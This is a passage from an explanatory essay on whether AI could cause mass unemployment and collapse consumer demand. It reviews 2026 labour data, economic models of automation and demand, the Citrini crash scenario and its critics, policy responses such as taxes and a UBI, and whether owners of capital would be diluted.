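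Korinek, one of the four organisers, said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may allow only a few years. He was on leave at the AI company Anthropic at the time. Acemoglu, who has often been sceptical of large claims about AI, also signed. Business Standard reports that he worries AI could do to office work what industrial robots did to manufacturing, but much faster.

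The letter is strong evidence of where professional opinion has moved but weak evidence of how fast displacement will be, because it gives no displacement rate and its claims are hedged with "may" and "could". A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Half expected no change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Someone with any of these views could sign the letter, because large-scale displacement need not cause a net loss of jobs if f stays high enough.

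### The labour market at the end of 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month (*U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). First-time claims for unemployment benefit had just hit a 57½-year low (*US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*, The Straits Times), and there were more job openings than unemployed people. The Federal Reserve was preparing to raise interest rates, which central banks don't do when they fear a collapse in employment.

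The unemployment rate makes the job market look slightly better than it is. The labour force shrank by about a million people over the year, which economists attribute to retirement and the immigration crackdown. According to International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*, about 6.9 million people were officially unemployed, and another 5.5 million wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. Including both groups gives a rate of about 7%. Mass unemployment would mean about 34 million unemployed people, five times the official number.

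The information industry, which includes software, publishing and telecoms, laid off 2.7% of its workers in October, its highest rate outside the start of the pandemic, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). If every employer laid off workers at that rate each month, and 25% of unemployed people found work each month, unemployment would settle near 10%. But the sector employs only about 2% of American workers, and layoffs across the economy were at their lowest in more than two years.

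Hiring is the weaker side of the market. By May, 27.5% of unemployed Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, up from 20.4% a year before, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). It warns that if demand falls, firms that are barely hiring can't reabsorb people who lose their jobs. The Dallas Fed describes a market that is comfortable for people with jobs and much worse for those trying to find one. Hiring has picked up somewhat since the start of 2026, and neither finding measures how much AI contributes to the problem.

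The best-known evidence on AI is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms present throughout the data. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4%, so there was no sign of general displacement.

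Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. That leaves employment in the exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay did not adjust. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where AI mainly assists the worker.

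Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded, both of which favour the AI explanation. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

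Even if AI explained all of it, the effect would be modest. Roughly 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If two-fifths of them are in the exposed occupations, the shortfall is a little over a million jobs, or about 0.7% of the labour force, and some of the missing workers will have found other work. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, reports research finding that the job-finding rate for this age group in exposed occupations fell by roughly 14%. Cutting f by that much in the formula, from 25% to 21.5%, raises unemployment from 3.8% to 4.4%, which is painful for a generation of graduates but far from mass unemployment.

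France shows a similar pattern. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net. Among young software developers and engineers the fall was 42%. After age 50 there is hardly any difference between exposed and unexposed occupations. But Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that departures from permanent jobs among the young also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations, so firms had fewer people to replace. About 600 of the roughly 6,000 firms in the study used AI intensively, and their total employment did not differ significantly from that of the rest. The researchers measured AI use only in early 2026, years after hiring began to diverge, so they can't say whether AI use caused the divergence.

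The pattern largely disappears in Canada. Statistics Canada compared hiring in the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026. Monthly hiring of workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in the jobs most open to replacement, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% in 2020 and 2021, so firms may simply have overhired during the pandemic.

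Unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 19 nevertheless passed 20% by mid-2026, according to *The Weakest Link*, a study of the country's youth labour market. *The Weakest Link* traces more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are having growing difficulty finding work. This finding fits the AI explanation better than the hiring figures do, and is hard to reconcile with them. The evidence from the three countries is consistent with AI having begun to lower f for some newcomers, but none of the three shows the general rise in s that would threaten an economic model.

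### Forecasts of AI and forecasts of jobs

In most published forecasts, employment changes slowly. Samuel Tombs of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics expects American job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because of AI. That would be roughly enough to keep unemployment steady, since the workforce is barely growing. French firms surveyed by the Banque de France expect AI to reduce their employment moderately over three years.

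The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked economists what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. Their median forecast was that the share of American adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to about 55% by 2050, and they attributed only part of the fall to AI. That is a loss of about 11% of the workforce over a quarter of a century. In spring 2020, a larger share of workers lost their jobs in just two months. In a fictional account of an AI-driven crash in 2028 by Citrini Research, an investment research firm, unemployment is just over 10%, half of what counts as mass unemployment.

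These forecasts could easily be too slow, because most forecasts of AI progress have been too slow over the past two years. In a tournament the same institute ran in 2022, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. An economist who expects robots and software to reach a given level in 2040 and plans for gradual change will be badly wrong if they reach it in 2030.

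Predictions of job losses, by contrast, have so far been too high. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later, American unemployment is slightly lower than when he spoke. The prediction could still come true by 2030, and today's low rate is weak evidence about the later years. If the rate of job loss doubled and the job-finding rate fell to 10%, an economy with 4% unemployment would pass 10% within six months, and most of the official figures that would confirm it come out a month late.

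## Would lost wages take the owners' profits with them?

Companies that lay people off also lose customers, since most people buy things with their wages. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, from Senator Sanders's office, asks where the demand for AI will come from when most of the public can't afford it. If there is no good answer, owners have reason to fear mass displacement even if nobody revolts and no government falls.

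In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas explores this worry using an example that Cunningham suggested. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who all live on fish and coconuts. Workers spend everything they earn, while each owner wants only ten of each food a day. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, because fish is now cheap. Then someone invents a coconut harvester. The workers now earn nothing and buy nothing, and the owners want only 200 items a day in total, so most of the machines' capacity of 10,000 goes unused.

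For a larger economy, Imas uses a standard formula for output when demand is the limit:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

Baseline spending, the amount households would spend whatever their income, starts at 38. Workers receive 60% of all income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. The average is 62 cents, so output is 38 ÷ 0.38, or 100. AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5% and prices by 30%. Baseline spending rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want, and average spending from each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Output drops to 40 ÷ 0.765, or 52, although the economy could now produce far more.

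The owners don't lose in this example. They received 40 at the start and end up with 95% of 52, which is nearly 50. As a group they lose only when

new output ÷ old output < old capital share ÷ new capital share

Here the right-hand side is 40 ÷ 95, so output would have to fall by 58% before owners' total income fell. In an ordinary recession profits drop quickly because sales fall while firms keep paying most of their staff, but when automation causes the slump, the wage bill shrinks first.

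Owners do worse in the version of Imas's model that includes investment. Firms that expect weak sales stop building, output settles at about 37, and owners receive about 35, an eighth less than before AI. Losing customers alone would probably not ruin owners as a group, but a collapse in investment on top of it could.

### Necessities and luxuries

Owners sell different things, which totals don't show. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which goods are ranked from most to least basic. Everyone buys one unit of each good, starting with the most basic, until their money runs out. A poor household might stop at shoes, while a richer one might get as far as foreign holidays.

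Anyone can make each good by an old method, which takes cO hours of ordinary labour per unit. A modern method takes only cN hours, but a single firm owns it and must also pay a fixed team of skilled staff, such as engineers and managers. The firm charges cO, just low enough to keep out rivals who use the old method, and earns cO − cN on each sale. The modern method is therefore profitable only if enough people buy the good to cover the cost of the team. Many of those buyers are skilled workers, whose higher pay lets them buy goods further up the ranking.

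AI then does the skilled team's work, which saves each owner the fixed cost. But skills no longer earn anything, so the middle class disappears and everyone lives on the wage for ordinary labour. Goods near the top of the ranking lose their market, and their makers go out of business.

A government could tax profits and pay the money out as a UBI. The number of goods that firms can still mass-produce is then

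l ÷ (cO(1 − t) + cN·t)

where l is a worker's income from ordinary labour and t is the tax rate on profits. The formula follows from two facts. A worker with income l plus the UBI can buy (l + UBI) ÷ cO goods, and each of those goods yields a profit of cO − cN per worker, of which the state pays out the fraction t. With l = 1, cO = 1 and cN = 0.5, it gives these results.

| Tax on profits | UBI per worker | Mass-produced goods | After-tax profit per good | Total after-tax profit |
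|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The UBI grows partly because spending it raises the profits that fund it. At a 50% tax, the first payment is 0.25. Workers spend it on goods they couldn't afford before, which creates another 0.125 of profit. Half of that goes back to them, and this repeats until the payment reaches 0.33.

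An owner whose product ranks at 0.8 sells to every worker without any UBI, so a tax only reduces that owner's profit. An owner whose product ranks at 1.2 sells nothing unless workers can afford 1.2 goods, which takes a tax of 33%. At that rate this luxury maker earns 0.33 per customer instead of zero, and any higher rate would reduce that profit. Every owner wants the lowest tax that lets workers afford their product, so only makers of luxuries want redistribution.

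The outcome then depends on politics. If a single luxury maker set policy, the result would usually be AI with a UBI, but if the state couldn't collect enough tax, that owner would prefer to restrict AI and keep the skilled jobs. When owners compete by paying politicians, the necessity makers outbid everyone else and the UBI falls to zero. They would pay to block AI only if they expected high taxes to come with it, for example because of popular pressure. Saint-Paul finds that this could change if owners value staying in business for its own sake. They would then pay more to keep AI out, because more of them would survive without it.

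The collapse of mass consumption threatens only part of the capitalist class, although Saint-Paul presents it as a threat to the class as a whole. Total profits are higher with AI and no redistribution than they were with a middle class, even though firms mass-produce fewer goods, because the makers of necessities gain more than the makers of luxuries lose.

These results depend heavily on three assumptions. First, owners' purchases count for nothing because there are so few owners. Second, prices never fall, so customers get none of the savings from AI. If competition pushed prices down to cN, a worker with no UBI could buy two goods, more than in any row of the table, though profits would vanish. Third, ordinary labour keeps its wage, which means AI has taken the office jobs but robots have not taken the manual ones, and the necessity makers are safe only while that lasts.

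### Why firms would not hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why owners would keep laying off workers even if they could see that layoffs destroy demand. In a hypothetical economy of seven equal firms, each worker costs $100 and AI does the same work for $60. A laid-off worker makes up 30% of the lost pay through benefits or another job, and workers spend 80% of their income. Each layoff therefore removes $56 of spending (80% of $70). The firm that makes the layoff saves $40 and loses only a seventh of that spending, or $8, so it gains $32 whatever the other firms do. But when all seven firms do the same, each saves $40 and loses $56.

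A monopolist would bear the whole $56 loss from replacing the worker, so it would keep the worker. Seven firms could agree not to automate, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. More competition makes things worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the damage it causes.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that over-automation harms both workers and owners. Owners earn less than they would if the firms limited automation together, but not always less than they did before AI. In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income with the firms, and each further task is harder to automate. Seven competing firms automate 65% of tasks, although 35% would maximise their joint profits. By the paper's formulas, they lose about three-quarters of the possible gain but still earn slightly more than before AI. Owners earn less than before AI only when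 it saves little compared with the spending it destroys.

The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on what the firms sell. According to the paper, including that spending makes the problem smaller but does not eliminate it.

### The Citrini scenario

The best-known account of owners losing along with workers is fiction. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (February 2026) is written as an investment memo from June 2028. Its preface calls it a scenario, not a prediction.

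In the story, AI agents let companies cut office staff and cancel software subscriptions. Software vendors lose sales, cut their own staff and spend the savings on more AI. Laid-off professionals take worse jobs, which pushes down pay in those jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Consumer spending falls sharply, because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of it. Software companies then default on loans that life insurers hold, and well-off borrowers start to miss mortgage payments. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, federal revenue is 12% below forecast and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

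Several of the scenario's dates have now passed. The unemployment rate can't yet be used to test the scenario, which also has it staying fairly low through 2026. The actual rate was 4.3% in January, according to The Dong-A Ilbo, and 4.0% in November. The scenario's early warning signs were in hiring, pay and share prices.

| | Scenario for autumn 2026 | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings | Under 5.5 million | 7.7 million in October |
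| Unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | About 0.9 |
| Pay after inflation | Falling for most of the year | Up 1.0% over the year to the third quarter |
| Nasdaq share index | Above 30,000 | October record of about 27,600 |
| Labour share | On its way to 46% by mid-2028 | 53.0% in the third quarter, a record low |

The Nasdaq's October record is an estimate based on The Next Web's report that a fall to 24,315 on 5 November left the index about 12% below its peak. Share prices therefore fell at the same time as in the scenario, but without the weak hiring and falling pay that the scenario also included. The labour share matches the scenario most closely, though it was falling long before 2026.

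Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal of Citrini's prediction within days. Its analysts attributed the prediction to ignorance of basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Citrini's scenario starts with software, but the analysts pointed out that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year (IBTimes UK, *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*).

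In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) criticises the scenario's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates. Albrecht argues that every dollar of output is income for somebody, and that owners either spend their income or save it. Their savings can pay for investment, and technology companies in the scenario itself spend hundreds of billions on data centres. Albrecht adds that falling prices would slow the spiral by letting people buy more.

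Albrecht is right about Ghost GDP, but the accounting rule applies only to what the economy produces. It doesn't guarantee that the economy will produce all it could. On Imas's island, every fish caught is income for an owner, but most of the nets still go unused.

Lost wages alone also don't explain the scenario's stock market crash. The labour share falls from 56% to 46%, so the owners' share rises from 44% to 54%. Output would have to fall by more than 18% before owners' total income fell. The memo describes a smaller recession than that, so most of the fall in share prices has to come from bad loans and fear.

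### Chen's equations

Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* complains that, without an explicit model, nobody can tell why the scenario's economy crashes. Less than three weeks after the memo appeared, Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, supplied one. Its central equation is, in words,

change in labour share = new tasks for people − tasks AI takes over − extra automation by firms whose sales disappoint

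The last term creates the spiral, because layoffs reduce spending and weak sales push firms to automate more. Chen describes three outcomes. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, the labour share holds steady or rises. If displacement is faster but AI progress stays below a threshold, the labour share falls to a lower level and stays there. Above the threshold, the spiral sustains itself and the labour share falls towards zero unless the government steps in.

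The proof does not support that threshold. To find out whether a fall in the labour share corrects itself, Chen calculates a number that has to be negative for the economy to be stable:

−(displacement − new tasks + demand feedback)

In this expression, more displacement or stronger feedback makes the number more negative, and so makes the economy more stable, while new tasks make it less stable. In the text, Chen claims the opposite about all three. The displacement term measures how automation responds to faster AI progress, but it should measure how automation responds to a change in the labour share. Setting the expression to zero also does not produce Chen's formula for the threshold.

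The formula also fits badly with the simulations. With the paper's own values, the threshold is AI progress of at least 44% a year. Chen simulates rates of 5%, 20% and 40% and presents 40% as the explosive case, although all three are below the threshold.

The simulated losses are therefore best treated as illustrations. With AI progress of 20% a year and no response from government, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over ten years. At 40% a year, it falls by 15% to 30%. For comparison, American consumption fell by 5.0% in the 2007–09 recession. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen values. The typical run was harmless, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. That percentage depends on the ranges Chen picked, so it isn't the probability of a crisis.

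Chen assumes that owners spend 15 cents of each extra dollar, but acknowledges that studies find 30 to 40 cents. If workers spend 85 cents, shifting 10% of national income from workers to owners cuts consumption by 7% of national income under Chen's assumption, but by only 5% if owners spend 35 cents.

The paper's argument about lenders is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the spiral. On Chen's assumptions, a borrower whose income is one and a half times their debt payments has about a 2% chance of defaulting in a year. That chance rises to 18% if their income falls by 20%, and to 40% if it falls by 30%. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed that most of these borrowers would keep earning what they earned when they took out the loan. Owners of banks and insurers could therefore lose heavily while the owners of data centres prospered. Chen notes that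 a national crisis would also require the losses to last, hit many borrowers at once and leave lenders unable to renegotiate.

### Who else could do the buying?

Companies may have customers other than workers. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that there would be no such problem, because AI would offer people remarkable new things to buy and falling prices would make their savings worth more. It adds that if AI companies earn billions, somebody must be buying, so prices must be low enough for most people to afford a great deal.

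Lost wages would not necessarily take the owners' profits with them. Companies need buyers, but those could be other companies or a few million rich households. Owners could have plenty of customers even if most people bought very little.

Owners could spend more themselves. In Imas's example, output would return to 100 if they spent 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20. Imas doubts that people with money ever run out of things to want, since earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games, and thinks AI would probably create new luxuries. But much of today's high spending comes from well-paid professionals whose wages AI could reduce, so today's rich may not keep spending as much.

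Firms could also buy from each other to build factories, power stations and more machines. In simulations by Korinek and Suh, an economy in which machines can do everything grows by 18% a year while wages stagnate, and much of its output goes to investment. Imas calculates that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to replace the lost consumption, which he considers unrealistic. China has invested more than 40% of its output for most of the past two decades, so the figure is extreme but not absurd. But firms would struggle to find enough profitable projects. Unless owners want growth for its own sake, the machines they build must eventually produce something that someone will buy.

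Central banks can encourage investment by cutting interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) find in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* that automation can cause a slump if policy doesn't react and a boom if the central bank keeps everyone employed. In the boom, workers end up consuming more because output grows more than enough to make up for their smaller share of it.

Full employment is hard to maintain for two reasons. At first, real wages have to fall to keep people in work while machines compete with them. Employers rarely cut nominal pay, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must accept either inflation or unemployment. Later, workers may spend so little that full employment would require an interest rate below zero, and central banks have little room to cut that far. Fornaro and Wolf think employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour would help with both problems, because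 they make workers cheaper to hire and leave workers more to spend.

Lost wages could also hurt the economy by reducing saving. Imas describes a model by the economist Seth Benzell and colleagues in which people save for retirement out of their pay. Better software first makes programmers more valuable, but good code accumulates until few new programmers are needed. Wages fall, young people save less and firms have less money to invest. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then sinks to 4.2% below its starting point, while the stock of machines and buildings shrinks by 65%. With a higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to react. The remedy would be to get more money to savers, rather than to spenders as on Imas's island.

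### Taxing the owners and paying everyone else

Governments can replace wage spending by buying things or giving people money. In 1944, government purchases were so large that households accounted for less than half of American demand. Neil Shearing, chief economist at the research firm Capital Economics, thinks the scenario overstates the danger but accepts that demand could fall if a few technology companies earned huge profits and saved them. In *On that AI “doom loop”* (2026), he recommends taxing those profits and spending the money, and cites the pandemic as proof that governments can act on a large scale.

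In Imas's numbers, with AI in place and output at 100, workers would receive 5 and owners 95, and total spending would be 63.5. Each dollar that a tax moved from owners to workers would add 70 cents of spending, so closing the gap of 36.5 between spending and output would take a transfer of about 52, or 55% of the owners' income. Owners would keep 43, which is more than the 40 they had before AI.

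Whether owners would gain from the tax again depends on investment. Without the tax, they get nearly 50 in the simple version and about 35 in the version where investment collapses. A tax that leaves them with 43 would make them worse off in the first case and better off in the second. Even in the second case, each owner would do best if only the others paid, a problem much like that of the seven firms that can't stop automating. A government would have to force them to pay, and whether it would is a separate question.

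A UBI would restore demand but would not slow layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a firm would still save $40 and lose $8 by replacing a worker, because people would receive the UBI either way. A tax on profits would not change the firm's choice either, since it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm decides. They favour a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that the layoff costs other firms, which would be $48 in the example with seven firms. This tax would stop that layoff, but a government would have to know how much spending each automated task destroyed, and the amount would differ between firms and change every year.

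Imas prefers a national investment fund that owns shares in companies and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's oil fund does. People could not sell their stake, so they could not lose it to fraud or have to sell it when short of money. A fund avoids some of the drawbacks of a tax, but the state would have to acquire the shares first, and buying them after AI had made them expensive would cost far more than buying them now.

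Any of these schemes needs a tax base that survives the loss of wages. Korinek and Lockwood warned that AI could eventually erode taxes on both labour and consumption. The immediate loss may be smaller than their warning suggests, because owners pay tax too. If workers receive about 60% of income, the EU's tax revenue (51.2% from labour, 21.9% from capital) implies that a euro paid to owners yields roughly two-thirds as much tax as one paid to workers. Moving ten points of national income to owners would then cost governments about 3% of their revenue. Moving 55 points, as in Imas's example, would cost about 17%, before counting any fall in output or in consumption taxes. Supporting the people who had lost their wages would cost more than the lost revenue.

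Those sums assume that governments could tax the new profits as easily as the old ones. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that falling tax receipts wouldn't matter if production were booming and the state could tax whatever it liked. A commenter replied that the new production would be harder to tax than wages. Employers deduct tax from wages before workers see the money, whereas a company can book its profits in a country with low taxes. Data centres are harder to move, and governments can meter their electricity, so a tax on computing might be harder to avoid. A country that taxed computing much more heavily than its neighbours would still risk losing future data centres to them.

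There also has to be enough extra output to share. If AI does a $100,000 job for $95,000, the $5,000 saving won't replace the worker's pay. If it does the job for $10,000, the $90,000 saving nearly would. The economist Phil Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the first case is possible but unlikely to last, because technology good enough to displace so many people would probably make total output grow very quickly. In the same interview, Imas worried more about people moving gradually into worse-paid jobs, as American telephone operators did between 1920 and 1940. Governments may not respond to such a gradual change because it may never look like an emergency.

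The speed of government support would also matter in a sudden crash. Chen expects new transfer programmes to take one to three years to set up, though in 2020 Congress acted within days. Chen's estimate could still hold for AI, because in 2020 people could see the cause, expected it to pass and agreed that the jobless were not to blame. Owners who had to fund permanent payments to people displaced by AI would have good reason to oppose the cost.

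## Would owning capital protect the rich?

Even owners who still have customers can lose their economic standing, because new firms may overtake theirs and a large fortune can become a small share of a much bigger economy. On one view, full automation would let today's fortunes grow without limit by removing the main constraint on them. On another, today's owners would decline in importance, as Britain's landed aristocracy did after the Industrial Revolution, even if nobody took anything from them.

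### Why fortunes might grow without limit

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next, because rich people save more and earn better returns. Most economists rejected this as an account of history. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, agree with them about the past but think Piketty's argument would hold under full automation.

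Their reasoning depends on how much an extra machine adds to production. While machines need people to run them, each extra machine adds less than the last if the number of workers stays the same. Suppose a country's owners hold $100 billion of capital and earn 10% on it, or $10 billion a year. If they save enough to double their capital but the number of workers doesn't grow, the return might drop to 4%. The owners would then earn only $8 billion, while wages would rise because each worker has more equipment. Under full automation, the new machines don't need workers. If the return stays at 10%, doubling the capital doubles the owners' income to $20 billion, which they can save and invest to increase their capital further.

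There is good evidence that a shortage of workers still limits the rich in this way. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is a fairly poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which would make little sense if workers were not the scarce input. The more this limit has mattered, the more would change if automation removed it.

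Most people would have little wealth to compound. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. The richest 1% hold 54% of the listed shares that American households own, the next 9% hold 39%, and the poorer half hold 1%. Homes make up about 50% of that half's wealth, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making computers or robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. The American figure, before taxes and benefits, is now 0.42.

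In practice the richest would probably save more and earn higher returns. If one fortune grows at 10% a year and another at 8%, the ratio between them doubles every 38 years. Large investors can also buy into young private companies that are closed to almost everyone else. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, according to Trammell and Patel. New companies are usually still private while they are growing fastest, so most of the gains go to founders, early staff and private investors.

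Money would probably buy more under AI automation than it does now. Today results often depend on talented people who are scarce, hard to recognise and more attached to their own ideas than to a salary. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, when he had about $4.7 billion. Elon Musk started SpaceX two years later with much less, and SpaceX has launched far more rockets. If AI could do the engineering, anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of the best engineer. Brilliant engineers without money have often overtaken the established rich, but they would then have little to sell.

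Some rich families would still fall behind. Trammell and Patel think the future would belong to those who start out richest, spend least and take the right amount of risk. An investor who keeps staking everything on good bets eventually loses it all, while one who takes no risk builds wealth too slowly. The Kelly rule is a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If a bet doubles the stake six times in ten and loses it otherwise, the Kelly stake is 20% of the investor's wealth each time. A family that spent or gambled away its fortune could hardly rebuild it, because the good jobs that helped the grandchildren of China's landlords recover would no longer exist.

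Taxes could interrupt this, and Trammell and Patel see a steep, worldwide tax on capital as more or less the only way to stop the gap from widening. A single country would struggle to collect such a tax because investors could invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after eight or nine years. At 100% a year, this would take about seven months. Robot factories also wouldn't need local workers, so companies could build them almost anywhere.

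### Why today's owners might be diluted

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people would lose control of the economy even if they owned all of it at the start and everything stayed peaceful. He is mainly concerned with AI systems that have their own money, but he bases the argument on cases where human newcomers displaced an established elite, so most of it also applies to today's rich. He points out that before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocracy owned most of the capital and ran the government, and industry needed enormous investment. If owning capital were enough to keep control of the economy, the aristocrats should have ended up owning the factories.

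One difficulty is that capital changes form. For centuries it was mostly farmland, which gave a modest and fairly predictable return. Mills, mines and railways were riskier but could grow much faster, and some people who started with a small loan and a single factory became richer than families with thousands of acres. The equivalents under AI might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet. Someone whose fortune is in office blocks would have to work out what to buy instead and find a buyer for the offices.

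Investors who try to own a little of everything through an index fund, which holds shares in all the companies on a list, could miss much of the growth in a technological revolution. Millidge argues that these funds mostly hold established companies, while most of the growth comes from new ones. No fund owns part of every start-up, and start-ups in a new field can be so profitable that they need little outside money, which leaves most of the shares with the founders. Trammell and Patel start from much the same fact but expect the very rich to get into the new firms. Both views could be right, because a dentist with a large pension might miss the boom while a sovereign wealth fund did not.

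Owners also don't capture all the value their property makes possible. Suppose a field is worth £100 a year to a farmer, but a mill on the same spot would earn £1,000 a year before rent. If the mill's founder knows this but the landlord doesn't, and neighbouring landlords would let similar fields for about £100, the landlord gets about £100 and the founder keeps about £900. Landlords could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus because everyone knew what a field could yield. New technology makes the value of property hard to judge, so more of the gain goes to people who understand the technology.

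Small losses of this kind add up. Millidge imagines the economy moving in rounds, with a little of the value going to newcomers each time:

old owners' share after n rounds = starting share × (1 − leak)ⁿ

With a leak of 1%, the old owners' share halves in about 69 rounds, and with 5% it halves in about 14. The formula applies the leak to all existing wealth in every round, though, and Millidge does not say how long a round lasts. Owners more often lose part of their wealth's growth than part of what they already hold. If old owners keep their existing wealth and the leak is instead a fixed fraction of each year's gains, their share halves after the economy has doubled 1 ÷ leak times.

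| Leak | Rounds until the share halves, if all wealth is at risk | Doublings of the economy until it halves, if only growth is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 100 |
| 5% | 14 | 20 |
| 20% | About 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

A 1% leak from growth hardly matters, because the old owners' share would halve only after the economy had doubled 100 times, to about 10^30 times its original size. Millidge thinks the real leak is far larger, and that established owners probably get less than half of the value that a growing economy creates, though he gives no data for this. If half of the growth leaked, the old owners' wealth would double while the economy doubled twice, so their share would halve. That takes about 47 years at 3% growth, and about eight years at the 18% in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy. The old owners would be twice as rich but have less influence.

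Finally, owning shares gives investors only limited control over a company. Managers know the company well, while an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. Millidge expects AI-run firms to widen this gap, since they could work faster than their owners could follow. Owners might lose practical control of their companies long before they lost their shares.

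Millidge thinks people with capital would probably see their fortunes grow quickly, and that most people might live better than today's billionaires even as their share of the economy shrank towards zero. He expects this shift to take decades or even centuries, and human political power to outlast human economic power. He accepts that companies have little direct reason to build AI agents that work for themselves, and wants governments to stop anyone from building them.

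### What happened to Britain's landowners

Britain's aristocracy lost its political dominance within a couple of generations. In 1880, 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons came from the nobility or gentry, according to The New York Review of Books. Between the world wars, barely a tenth of members came from landed families. *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, in the London Review of Books, adds that the same class had run the countryside as magistrates, dominated the cabinet and supplied nearly every prime minister.

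The traditional explanation for the British aristocracy's loss of power is a farming slump. In the late 1870s, railways reached the North American prairies and cheap wheat flooded into Britain, while bad harvests and cattle disease hit British farms. According to the New York Review of Books, the resulting collapse in land values destroyed the aristocracy's power, and only dukes with urban estates came through fairly unharmed.

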